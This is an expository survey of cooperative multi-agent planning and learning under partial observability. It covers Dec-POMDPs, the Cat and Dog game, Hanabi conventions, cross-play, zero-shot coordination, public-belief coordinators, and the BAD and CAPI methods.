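# Search and learning in cooperative teams of agents, with and without prior agreement

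## Teams with one reward and separate information

In artificial intelligence and control theory, a cooperative team is a group of agents that receive the same reward but have different information about the world. The agents may be robots, programs or people. Each has its own sensors (or its own hand of cards) and chooses its own actions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots that push a box together. Sending messages takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so a planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages, when it can rely only on its own sensors.

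Agents that share one reward gain nothing by deceiving each other. But each agent's best action depends on what its partners will do, and what a partner's action reveals depends on the rule the partner used to choose it. Agents can agree on these rules before they start, then improve their play through learning (adjusting the rules over many practice games) and search (simulating possible continuations at the moment of decision). Both are much harder without prior agreement, because each agent has to guess how the others choose their actions and how they will interpret its own.

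### The model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It extends a simpler model of one agent, the Markov decision process, in which the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the state and the action together fix the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the partially observable version the agent receives an observation that may leave the state uncertain. The decentralised version has several agents, each with its own observations. Following the definition that Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a Dec-POMDP consists of

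- agents $i = 1, \dots, N$;
- a finite set of states $s$, with a probability distribution $b_0$ for the first state;
- a finite set of actions for each agent, where $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$ is the joint action, one action per agent;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$;
- a single reward function $R(s, a)$, which pays every agent the same amount;
- a finite set of observations for each agent, with probabilities for the observations $o^1, \dots, o^N$ that the agents receive, given the current state and the last joint action;
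- a horizon $T$, the last time step.

At each step $t$ agent $i$ receives $o^i_t$ and chooses $a^i_t$. Everything it has seen and done so far is its action-observation history, written $\tau^i_t$. This lists the agent's observations and actions in the order they occurred, starting with its first observation and ending with the latest one, $o^i_t$.

A policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each such history. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N)$ is one policy for each agent, taken together, and its value is the expected return

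$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In short games it is usually 1. The team wants the joint policy with the highest $J$. Some deterministic joint policy always attains that maximum, so a team that can agree on its policy loses nothing by leaving out randomness.

Most of the difficulty comes from each agent having only its own history. Designers may work out all the policies together on one computer, with full knowledge of the game, but in decentralised execution agent $i$ can use only $\tau^i_t$ during play. With a single agent, the model reduces to the ordinary partially observable case, where the agent can compress its history into one set of probabilities over states and plan from that. As *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*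 (2014) notes, a team generally has no such single estimate. Two agents with different histories hold different probabilities, and each must also predict actions that depend on histories it has not seen. Planning for two or more agents is provably harder than planning for one.

An agent can still form probabilities of its own. Write $\tau_t$ for the full record of the game, including the states that the agent did not see. The agent's private belief is

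$$B^i(\tau_t) = P(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t, \pi),$$

the probability of each full record, given its own history and the policies it takes its partners to have followed. The $\pi$ in this formula is easy to overlook. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that the value of a joint policy from a known full record is well defined, while its value from one agent's history is not, until someone specifies which policy led there. The same observation can support quite different beliefs under different assumptions about the partner.

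### Cat and Dog

A two-move game is enough to show this. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The version here has the same payoffs and comes from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents built on large language models.

Two players, Alice and Bob, stand on either side of a wall. Alice sees an animal on her side, a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. She moves first and can end the game for a joint reward of 1, remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, switch on a light on Bob's side, or leave the light off. Removing the wall subtracts 5 from the joint reward, while switching on the light or leaving it off doesn't change the reward. Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob then guesses the animal or passes. A right guess adds 10 to the joint reward, a wrong one subtracts 10, and a pass adds 0.5. The players have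 no other way to communicate.

| Alice | Bob | Joint total |
|---|---|---|
| ends the game | (no move) | 1 |
| removes the wall | guesses right | 5 |
| removes the wall | guesses wrong | −15 |
| removes the wall | passes | −4.5 |
| sets the light on or off | guesses right | 10 |
| sets the light on or off | guesses wrong | −10 |
| sets the light on or off | passes | 0.5 |

Alice has two possible histories when she acts (she has seen a cat or a dog) and four actions, so she has 16 deterministic policies. Bob has four possible histories (light on, light off, cat in view, dog in view) and three actions, so he has 81. Of the 1,296 joint policies, 18 earn the maximum of 10 every time, and they fall into two groups of nine. In one group, a lit bulb means "cat" and a dark one means "dog"; in the other, the meanings are reversed. Policies within a group differ only in what Bob would do if the wall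 came down, which never happens under these policies.

Suppose Bob sees the light on. If he thinks Alice follows the first rule, his private belief puts probability 1 on the cat. If he thinks she follows the second, it puts probability 1 on the dog, and if he thinks she flips the switch at random, it puts one half on each. A guess that is right with probability $q$ is worth $20q - 10$ to him, so he should guess only when $q$ exceeds 0.525 and otherwise pass. If Alice thinks Bob follows her rule with probability $p$ and the opposite rule otherwise, using the light is worth $20p - 10$ to her. This is better than the safe 5 from removing the wall only when $p$ exceeds 0.75.

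### Common knowledge and conventions

For $p$ to be high, Alice and Bob must have the same rule in mind, Alice must expect Bob to apply it, Bob must expect Alice to have used it, and each must expect the other to expect this. Philosophers and game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, a fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. Suppose each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may still think the others expect the class to start on time. If someone announces the delay to the whole room, everyone knows about it, knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*.

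In a Dec-POMDP, the rules of the game are common knowledge by assumption. An event is also common knowledge if all agents see it and can see that the others see it too. The notation $\tau^G_t$ denotes the part of the history that is common knowledge to the whole group. In Cat and Dog, this includes the state of the light, but it includes the animal only if Alice removes the wall. Policies can also be common knowledge if the agents openly agreed on them beforehand. An action then carries more information than its physical effects do.

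Lewis needed the concept of common knowledge for his account of convention, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy. In this account, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which the members of a group all want to match one another and there is more than one plausible way to do so. Some groups shake hands in greeting, others bow, and either works if everyone does it. A convention is therefore arbitrary, because it could have been otherwise. Some things that everyone does are not conventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives eating, sleeping and breathing as examples.

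The two readings of Alice's light fit this description. For teams of agents, a convention is a shared rule for choosing or reading actions that works only because the partners also follow it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that once a convention gives a signal a meaning, the absence of the signal has a meaning too, so a dark bulb is a message just as a lit one is.

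Removing the wall, by contrast, lets Bob see the cat regardless of what he thinks of Alice. The action gives him grounded information, meaning information that follows from the rules of the game alone, whatever the partner meant. The team gives up 5 in reward to do this without a convention.

### Hanabi

Most experiments on such teams use a much larger game, Hanabi. It is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which each player can see every hand except their own. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a test for artificial intelligence and described its rules.

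The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players and four cards in larger games. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. It starts with eight information tokens and three lives, and on each turn the active player does one of the following.

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank to one partner and points out all the cards in that partner's hand that match. The hand must contain at least one such card. A hint costs one token, and with no tokens left nobody can give one.
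- Discard a card. This recovers a token and is legal only when the team has fewer than eight. All players see the discarded card.
- Play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour it goes on the stack, and completing a stack with a 5 earns back a token. If it does not fit, the card goes to the discards and the team loses a life.

After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when someone has drawn the last card and every player has had one more turn. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Much of the early research instead counted the cards played up to that point, which makes the results of teams that take risks look better. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of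 cooperation between people and programs, calls the score under the published rules the "strict score" and records both numbers. They differ only in games that end with the third lost life, but these can be common when partners are badly matched.

Even though one hint can mark several cards, a team has too few hints to identify every card literally, so good players make each hint convey more than its literal content. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints for 25 cards, each of which has both a colour and a rank to identify. A team starts with eight hint tokens and can recover at most four by completing stacks before the fifth ends the game, and at most 17 by discarding cards before the deck runs out.

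They do this by asking why a partner acted. Suppose a partner points out that one of your cards is green. The card's colour is grounded information. If the team has a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is playable, you also know that you can play it now, even without knowing its rank. Hu and colleagues use this example in their 2021 paper and add that players can build conventions on top of other conventions. For example, declining to play a card that a hint marked as playable can signal something more urgent.

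Experienced players extend this reasoning in a move they call the finesse. The first player gives the third a hint about a 2 that is not yet playable. The second player sees the 2 and realizes that the third player is about to play it by mistake. The only sensible explanation for the hint is that the second player holds the missing 1, in some predictable position such as the most recently drawn card, and should play it first. The team then plays two cards using one hint token. If the second player does not reason this way, the third player misplays the 2, and the team loses a life and a useful card.

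Hayler and colleagues treat Cat and Dog as an abstraction of Hanabi, and the smaller game does isolate the choice between a plain message that gives up more reward and a conventional one that gives up less. But Alice's light only signals, whereas nearly every signal in Hanabi also uses up a token or a card. A Hanabi game also runs for dozens of turns, so one misreading can distort the beliefs behind many later moves.

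### Self-play and cross-play

Teams are usually trained by self-play, in which the agents practise together and are then tested with the same partners. The self-play score of a joint policy is $J(\pi)$. In purely competitive two-player games, such as chess or heads-up poker, self-play is a sound way to prepare for strangers. An equilibrium in these games is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and if there are several equilibria, the players can follow different ones without changing the result. Bard and colleagues stress that cooperative games lack this property. Both light conventions in Cat and Dog are equilibria with the highest possible return, but they don't work together if each player follows a different one.

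Cross-play measures how well such halves fit. It is the practice of testing agents with partners from a separate training run. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be two joint policies for a two-player game, from two independent runs. Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of seating the players:

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

Here $\pi_A^1$ is the first player's part of $\pi_A$, and $\pi_B^2$ is the second player's part of $\pi_B$. To judge a training method, researchers run it several times and score every pairing in a grid, with rows for the first player's run and columns for the second player's. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores.

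Suppose $\pi_A$ is "lit means cat" and $\pi_B$ is "lit means dog". Each scores 10 in self-play. In cross-play they score −10 whichever one plays Alice, which is the worst a pair can do when Alice leaves the wall standing. Now suppose $\pi_C$ is a cautious policy in which Alice removes the wall, and Bob names the animal if he can see it and passes if he cannot. It scores 5 in self-play and with any other team that plays the same way. Paired with $\pi_A$, it scores 5 when it plays Alice (provided that the Bob of $\pi_A$ names an animal he can see) and 0.5 when it plays Bob, because its Bob passes. The cross-play score is the average, 2.75. The ranking of policies and the size of the differences between them therefore do not carry over from self-play to cross-play. In Hanabi, too, agents with excellent self-play scores can score close to zero with unfamiliar partners.

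### How much the agents agree on beforehand

Whether a low cross-play score matters depends on who the partners will be and what their designers could agree on in advance. Methods for cooperative teams differ in how much prior agreement they assume, and most research has focused on three levels.

At the top of the scale, the agents agree on everything. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that all players know a common joint policy, called the blueprint, before the game begins. In the most demanding version of the method, they also agree on the search procedure by which any of them may depart from the blueprint, including the random seed that fixes every random choice in the simulations. Each agent can then reproduce its partner's computation exactly, so the team's actual policy stays common knowledge even as it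 changes during the game. This suits a team with a single designer, where cross-play does not arise because the agents never play with partners from outside the team.

With less prior agreement, the designers agree only on a learning rule, a procedure that takes any game and returns a policy. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) first stated this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They imagine independent designers whose agents will have to interact in Dec-POMDPs that nobody knows yet, and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Their practical example is self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day. Each designer applies the rule alone to train a complete joint policy, then keeps one player's part of it. The parts are first combined in the test, with no chance to adapt beforehand. Zero-shot coordination is the problem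 of scoring well in that test.

It is hard to distinguish a learning rule from a policy written as a rule. The "rule" "in Cat and Dog, lit means cat" would solve the game but defeat the purpose. Hu and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by assuming that the designers share no labels for actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues found this assumption too weak, and proposed that designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the distinction between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. It remains vague, and claims to have solved zero-shot coordination depend partly on how researchers draw it.

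Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation without any prior agreement. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, ten years before the work on learning rules. Their example is a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help. They all want the same thing, but they do not all speak the same language, and none of them knows who has a phone or medical training. An ordinary team of football-playing robots, by contrast, arrives with shared protocols and what Stone and colleagues call a "locker room agreement".

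In their proposed test, the tester draws a task and a team that can already perform it to some minimum standard, removes one member at random, and puts the candidate agent in the empty place. The better ad hoc player is the one whose teams score higher over many repetitions. The candidate may know the kind of task and the pool its teammates come from, but it does not know which of them it has joined, and it cannot change them. An agent with no prior agreement can therefore still know a good deal beforehand. When Bard and colleagues adapted the test to Hanabi, they recommended letting the candidate watch ten games among its future partners first.

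Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differ in what the designer controls, though people often treat them as one problem because both concern partners who have never trained together. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer builds what Stone and colleagues call "fundamentally an individual agent", which takes its partners as it finds them and usually has to learn about them during play. In zero-shot coordination, the designer's rule shapes the partners as well. Each agent can assume that its partners' designers also prepared them to meet strangers, and in the pure form of the problem it has no time to revise its policy.

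The two problems can call for different actions. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but which one varies between training runs. An ad hoc player who joins a random member of this population can do no better than pick one of the nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11, and would earn nothing from the tenth. Designers who can choose a learning rule for everyone should choose one that leads to the tenth lever, because it is the only one that separate agents can single out without a label, and it gives both of them 0.9 every time.

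## Planning for the whole team from shared information

A designer who controls the whole team can look for the best joint policy before play starts. The obstacle is the number of policies.

### Why the best joint policy is hard to find

Take two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations per step, in a game of five steps where the first action comes before any observation. A deterministic policy must name an action for every situation the agent could face. As *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out, the sequence of observations is enough to identify the situation, because an agent that never randomises can work out its own past actions. There is one such sequence before the first action, two before the second, then 4, 8 and 16, which makes 31 in all. With two choices for each, an agent has $2^{31}$ policies, about 2.1 billion,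 and the pair has $2^{62}$, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. A sixth step would raise the number of joint policies to $2^{126}$. In general, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations (at least two) has

$$|A|^{\,(|O|^h - 1)/(|O| - 1)}$$

deterministic policies over $h$ steps. The exponent itself grows exponentially with $h$, so the count is doubly exponential.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no shortcut is always fast, which a large count alone would not show. Their theorem concerns whether a given Dec-POMDP, with a horizon shorter than the number of states, has a joint policy with an expected return of at least $K$. With two or more agents, this question is NEXP-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) and is as hard as anything in it. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential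 in the length of the problem's description. No algorithm can therefore answer every such question in polynomial time, and any algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. For one agent with partial observations, the known exact algorithms take only exponential time.

Their proof shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It turns a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match into a game for two agents. The environment picks two positions on the grid and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if they receive the same position and name different tiles. Neither agent knows which position the other received, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both answer from the same valid tiling of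 the entire grid. The game is short because a position takes few bits to describe, but a policy for it is as large as the grid.

Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies teams whose members do not affect each other's states or observations, and teams that work towards a fixed goal. The complexity of these problems ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. Communication can improve the agents' performance, but it did not change the worst-case complexity of any class studied.

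It takes less computation to improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, stopping when no agent can gain by changing alone. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy. In Cat and Dog, for example, suppose Alice always removes the wall and Bob passes whenever he cannot see the animal, for a return of 5. If Alice alone switches to using the light, Bob passes and the return falls to 0.5. If Bob alone changes how he responds to the light, the return stays at 5 because Alice never leaves the wall standing. Reaching the return of 10 requires a joint deviation, a change that raises the return only if two or more agents change together.

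### A coordinator who sees only common knowledge

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to plan for all the agents together without comparing complete policies. They begin with an example in which two agents see the same shared bit, and each also sees a private bit before choosing between two actions. An agent can see four combinations of bits, so it has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the pair has $16^2 = 256$. But both agents know the shared bit, so a planner can solve a separate problem for each of its two values. In each problem, an agent needs only a rule from its private bit to an action. Each agent has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs per problem, so the planner compares 32 pairs instead of 256.

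Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees the shared bit but neither private bit. The coordinator cannot determine the right actions, but can use common knowledge to choose a prescription for each agent, which is a rule that specifies an action for each thing the agent might privately know.

In a longer game the coordinator does this at every step. The private part of agent $i$'s history, $p^i_t$, is what remains of $\tau^i_t$ after removing the common part $\tau^G_t$. The procedure is as follows.

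1. The coordinator holds a public belief, the probabilities over what has happened given only what is common knowledge. It covers the state and everyone's private information: $B^G_t(s, p) = P(s_t = s,\, p_t = p \mid \tau^G_t, \Gamma_0, \dots, \Gamma_{t-1})$, where $p = (p^1, \dots, p^N)$ and the $\Gamma$s are the earlier prescriptions.
2. From this belief the coordinator chooses $\Gamma_t = (\Gamma^1_t, \dots, \Gamma^N_t)$, one prescription per agent.
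3. Each agent looks up its own action, $a^i_t = \Gamma^i_t(p^i_t)$. The team receives its reward and the state changes.
4. Some of what happened becomes common knowledge, such as actions that everyone saw. The coordinator updates the public belief and returns to the second step.

The belief has to include private information as well as the state because the agents' later actions depend on it.

The update in the last step is what lets an action carry a message. Suppose the agents take turns and everyone sees agent $i$ choose action $a$. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayes' rule in a form that amounts to

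$$B^G_{\text{new}}(s, p) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\Gamma^i(p^i) = a]\; B^G(s, p)}{\sum_{s', p'} \mathbb{1}[\Gamma^i(p'^i) = a]\; B^G(s', p')}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The coordinator therefore rules out every possibility in which the prescription would have produced a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A further step accounts for any physical effects of the action. The result depends on the whole prescription, including the actions it assigns to private information that the agent does not have.

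Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator faces an ordinary partially observable problem with a single decision-maker. Its hidden state is $(s_t, p_t)$, its action is the set of prescriptions, and its observation is the new common knowledge. They also prove that nothing is lost in the translation. Any joint policy becomes a strategy for the coordinator if one fixes the common history and reads off what each policy would do for each private history, and any strategy for the coordinator converts back into a joint policy with the same expected return. The best strategy can therefore be computed backwards from the end of the game. With no discounting,

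$$V_t(B) = \max_{\Gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}(B^G_{t+1}) \mid B^G_t = B,\ \Gamma_t = \Gamma\right],$$

where $V_{T+1} = 0$. The public belief thus gives a team the single estimate from which a lone agent would plan.

The construction still works if nothing becomes common knowledge during play, but it helps little, because the coordinator learns nothing along the way and in effect chooses complete policies in advance. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats this case as one end of a range and concludes that the approach is practical when agents have little private information. The monograph also connects the approach to programs for poker and other competitive games, where two opposing coordinators choose prescriptions from a public belief. The construction therefore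 depends on who knows what and does not require a shared reward.

### Working through Cat and Dog

In Cat and Dog, Alice privately knows the animal, and Bob has no private information. The public belief starts at one half for each animal. The coordinator can give Alice any of $4^2 = 16$ prescriptions, which are her deterministic policies.

Suppose the coordinator prescribes "on for a cat, off for a dog" and the light goes on. The public belief becomes

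$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Under the constant prescription "on for either animal", the same light leaves it unchanged:

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{on}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

Everything Bob knows is common knowledge, so a prescription for him is a single action. His best action is to guess, worth 10, when the public belief is certain, and to pass, worth 0.5, when it splits evenly between the two animals. Removing the wall also makes the belief certain, but reduces the reward by 5. The coordinator then works back to Alice's move, averaging the values over the two animals.

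| Prescription for Alice | How many | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Light on for one animal, off for the other | 2 | 10 |
| Set the light for one animal, remove the wall for the other | 4 | 7.5 |
| Set the light for one animal, end the game for the other | 4 | 5.5 |
| Remove the wall for both | 1 | 5 |
| Remove the wall for one, end the game for the other | 2 | 3 |
| End the game for both | 1 | 1 |
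| Same light setting for both | 2 | 0.5 |

The calculation needs 25 values, three for Bob at each of three beliefs and 16 for Alice, whereas comparing complete policies would need 1,296. It also escapes the trap at 5, because when the coordinator changes Alice's prescription, it also changes the public belief that follows from seeing the light, and with it Bob's best reply. Two of Alice's prescriptions, the two light conventions, reach the optimal value of 10.

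Whether a team should act on its private signals can depend on the penalty for choosing different actions, even when the accuracy of the signals stays the same. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers must each enter one of two doors, and each has a private signal that points to the victim's door with probability 0.8. The team earns 10 if both enter the right door and loses 10 if both enter the wrong one. If splitting up loses 2, the best prescription is for both to follow their signals, for an expected return of 5.36. If it loses 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and they do better by ignoring them and both entering the same fixed door, for an expected return of 0. A planner who saw both signals would have an expected return of 6 in either case.

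### Why ties matter

The team does not need an actual coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan explain that the coordinator's calculation uses only information that all agents have, so each agent can do it alone. Alice and Bob start from the same public belief and find the same best prescriptions. Each then applies their own prescription, sees the same public events and updates the public belief in the same way.

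This works only if the agents also choose the same prescription when several are equally good. In Cat and Dog, if Alice's copy of the calculation selects "on for a cat" and Bob's selects "on for a dog", the team loses 10 although neither has made an error. In a longer game, the agents would from then on hold different "public" beliefs and interpret each other's actions by different rules.

Mahajan and Mannan's example, two devices that share a communication channel, contains a tie of this kind. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is free and exactly one device transmits. Each device can store one packet of data and sees what the other did on the previous step, so after a collision both know that each has a packet waiting. For all five transmission costs in the example, the optimal rule after a collision on a free channel is for one device to transmit and the other to wait, and it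 makes no difference which. If the devices break the tie separately, they may both transmit and collide again, or both wait and leave the channel unused.

The agents can break ties with a fixed rule, such as "take the first prescription on the list", if they all have the same list. When the calculation uses random samples, they also need the same random numbers. In *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019) let each agent search for prescriptions by simulating possible futures, with more simulations for the promising ones. The agents agree on a random seed beforehand, so their separate searches draw identical samples and return identical prescriptions without messages. Given the true public belief, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. In a small test, two programs defended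 a computer network, each learning of the other's alarms and actions one step late, and their average performance improved as they ran more simulations.

### The number of prescriptions

An agent with $|A|$ actions and $|P|$ possible pieces of private information has $|A|^{|P|}$ prescriptions. In the network test, each defender had 16 prescriptions, which made 256 pairs. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents with four actions and eight private observations each have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations to consider at a single step. A cleverer conversion cannot avoid this growth in general. If one could quickly turn every Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem of modest size, team planning would be no harder than planning for one agent. That would contradict the NEXP result unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

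Hanabi is far too large for the exact method. In the two-player game, a player has up to 20 actions, and a prescription must assign one of them to each of the millions of hands that the partner might hold. The public belief is also too large, since there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of starting hands.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) was the first method to use the public belief in a game of this size. Foerster and colleagues made this feasible with two main approximations.

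The first concerns the choice of prescription. BAD uses a neural network to choose one without listing them all. The network takes the public belief, the other public information and one possible private observation, and returns probabilities for the actions. BAD then draws an action separately for each private observation, and these actions together form the prescription. The computation grows in proportion to the number of private observations instead of exponentially, and in practice the program only needs to fill in the entries it uses. The agents share a random seed, so they all draw the same prescription.

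The shared seed also helps the agents learn. Learning requires them to try new things, but if Alice experimented by flipping the switch at random, Bob could not infer anything she knows from the light, and the pair would have trouble discovering a code. BAD instead randomly chooses a whole prescription, which Bob also knows because he shares the seed. He can therefore read the light correctly even while Alice is experimenting.

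The second approximation is to store the belief as a separate probability distribution for each card position, as though the cards were independent. After an action, BAD samples hands from the current belief (3,000 per update in training and 20,000 in the final test), checks which of them would have led to that action under the prescription, and reweights the possibilities for each card. The cards are not really independent, because one card cannot be in two places, so BAD also repeatedly adjusts each position's distribution for the copies that the other positions probably hold.

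BAD averaged 24.17 points out of 25 over 100,000 games of two-player Hanabi and reached a perfect score in 58.6% of them. That average uses a more lenient count than the published rules, under which it was 23.92. The earlier published record for a learning program was about nine points lower, but the public belief accounts for little of that gain. Foerster and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks, which summarise past observations in an internal memory. The better version averaged 23.92 by the lenient count, a quarter of a point below BAD, though it reached a perfect score in only 47.5% of games.

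The belief calculation also lets researchers measure how much the agents communicate by convention. About 40% of the information that BAD's players had about their hidden cards came from conventions, and the rest came from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. In one easily recognised convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play its newest card, whatever the card's colour. The partner did so on its next action in over 80% of cases. All the best agents in the study used two colours in this way.

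### CAPI and exact beliefs in small games

BAD's approximations can keep it from finding an optimal joint policy even in games small enough to solve without them. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, report that BAD cannot solve one of the six games in their Tiny Hanabi suite, all of which are small enough for a computer to try every joint policy. They designed CAPI (cooperative approximate policy iteration) to find optimal joint policies more reliably in smaller games, giving up the ability to scale to Hanabi.

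CAPI keeps the exact public belief. At each decision, a policy, which may be a neural network, proposes a limited number of joint prescriptions. For each one, CAPI computes the expected immediate reward, every possible public observation and the public belief that would result from each observation. A value network estimates the value of these new beliefs. CAPI selects the prescription with the highest total of expected immediate reward and expected future value, then trains the policy to propose it more often and the value network to predict its total. As in BAD, the policy chooses the entries of a prescription independently, which could leave it stuck at a mediocre solution. Comparing several complete prescriptions may help it find a better one.

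Sokota and colleagues tested CAPI on two games. In Trade Comm, each of two players receives one of 12 items, unseen by the other. Each in turn says one of 12 words, then both privately request one of 144 possible trades. The team earns 1 if both request the trade that swaps the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. Twelve words are just enough to identify the items, but the first player alone could match words to items in about 479 million one-to-one ways, and a team that does not communicate succeeds on average once in 144 games. At the final step, each player has $144^{12}$ possible prescriptions, about $8 \times 10^{25}$. Storing the policy as a probability for each trade given each item takes only $12 \times 144 = 1{,}728$ probabilities per player.

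The second game, Abstracted Tiny Bridge, has more than 50,000 states before the end of play. Two players each hold one of 12 hands and make bids that describe the hand and set the contract. Each bid limits later bids, so a player has to weigh the information a bid gives their partner against what it commits the team to.

| Game | Runs in which CAPI found an optimal joint policy | Same result for five comparison methods |
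|---|---|---|
| Trade Comm | 30 of 32 | none in 32 runs each |
| Abstracted Tiny Bridge | 18 of 32 | none in 32 runs each |

The comparison methods train the agents' policies without planning from a public belief. In Trade Comm they had 24 hours and up to 100 million games, while CAPI had 2,000 games. These counts are not directly comparable, because one CAPI game covers every possible public branch and uses the exact probabilities from the rules, whereas the other methods learn from individual games. The Tiny Hanabi suite allows a closer comparison. Sokota and colleagues applied Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, to the coordinator's problem. Q-learning applied this way solved all six games, while the five other methods solved between one and four each. All the methods used simple tables instead of neural networks, so the advantage there came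 from working on the coordinator's problem and not from a larger model.

CAPI is limited by its use of the exact public belief. Its input includes a number for every piece of private information each player might have, and in most games that list grows exponentially. Sokota and colleagues hoped for a single method that would match CAPI on small games and BAD on large ones, and suggested that it would have to learn compressed forms of both the public belief and the prescriptions. Lerer and colleagues avoid choosing whole prescriptions by starting from an agreed blueprint and searching only for a better next action.

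## Training a joint policy that separate agents can carry out

When a game is too large for exact planning, designers usually obtain a joint policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agents play many practice games and adjust their policies to earn higher rewards. BAD also learns this way, but its designers had to program how the public belief changes after each action. Most methods don't compute an explicit belief. Each agent's policy is a neural network that receives only that agent's own history, and the agent has to learn during training what to infer from its partners' actions.

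### What the learner sees and what the agents keep

The standard approach is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the dominant one for cooperative teams. Training takes place in a simulator, where one program has access to the full state and every agent's history, actions and policy. At test time, agent $i$ has only its trained network and its own history $\tau^i_t$. In Hanabi, for example, the training program may use a player's own cards to estimate how well the game is going, but the player's policy may not. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), Amato traces the idea back to Dec-POMDP planning and to work on team decisions in the 1950s. Nobody has defined centralised training formally, and Amato takes it to include any information or coordination that is available in training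 but not afterwards.

This kind of training is a form of prior agreement. The networks adapt to each other over millions of games, and the designer then gives each agent a network that fits its partners' networks. Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions often all receive copies of one network. Nobody has to choose the team's conventions or even be able to state them. A designer can also give Alice a copy of Bob's network, so that she can calculate what he would do in any situation.

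One might instead train the whole team as a single agent whose policy takes in every agent's history. Separate agents could not carry out such a policy, and it can be hard to learn even in simulation. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that training this way often left one agent active and the other "lazy". They compare this to two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the team scores less on average when the other shoots, so the other learns not to shoot and never improves.

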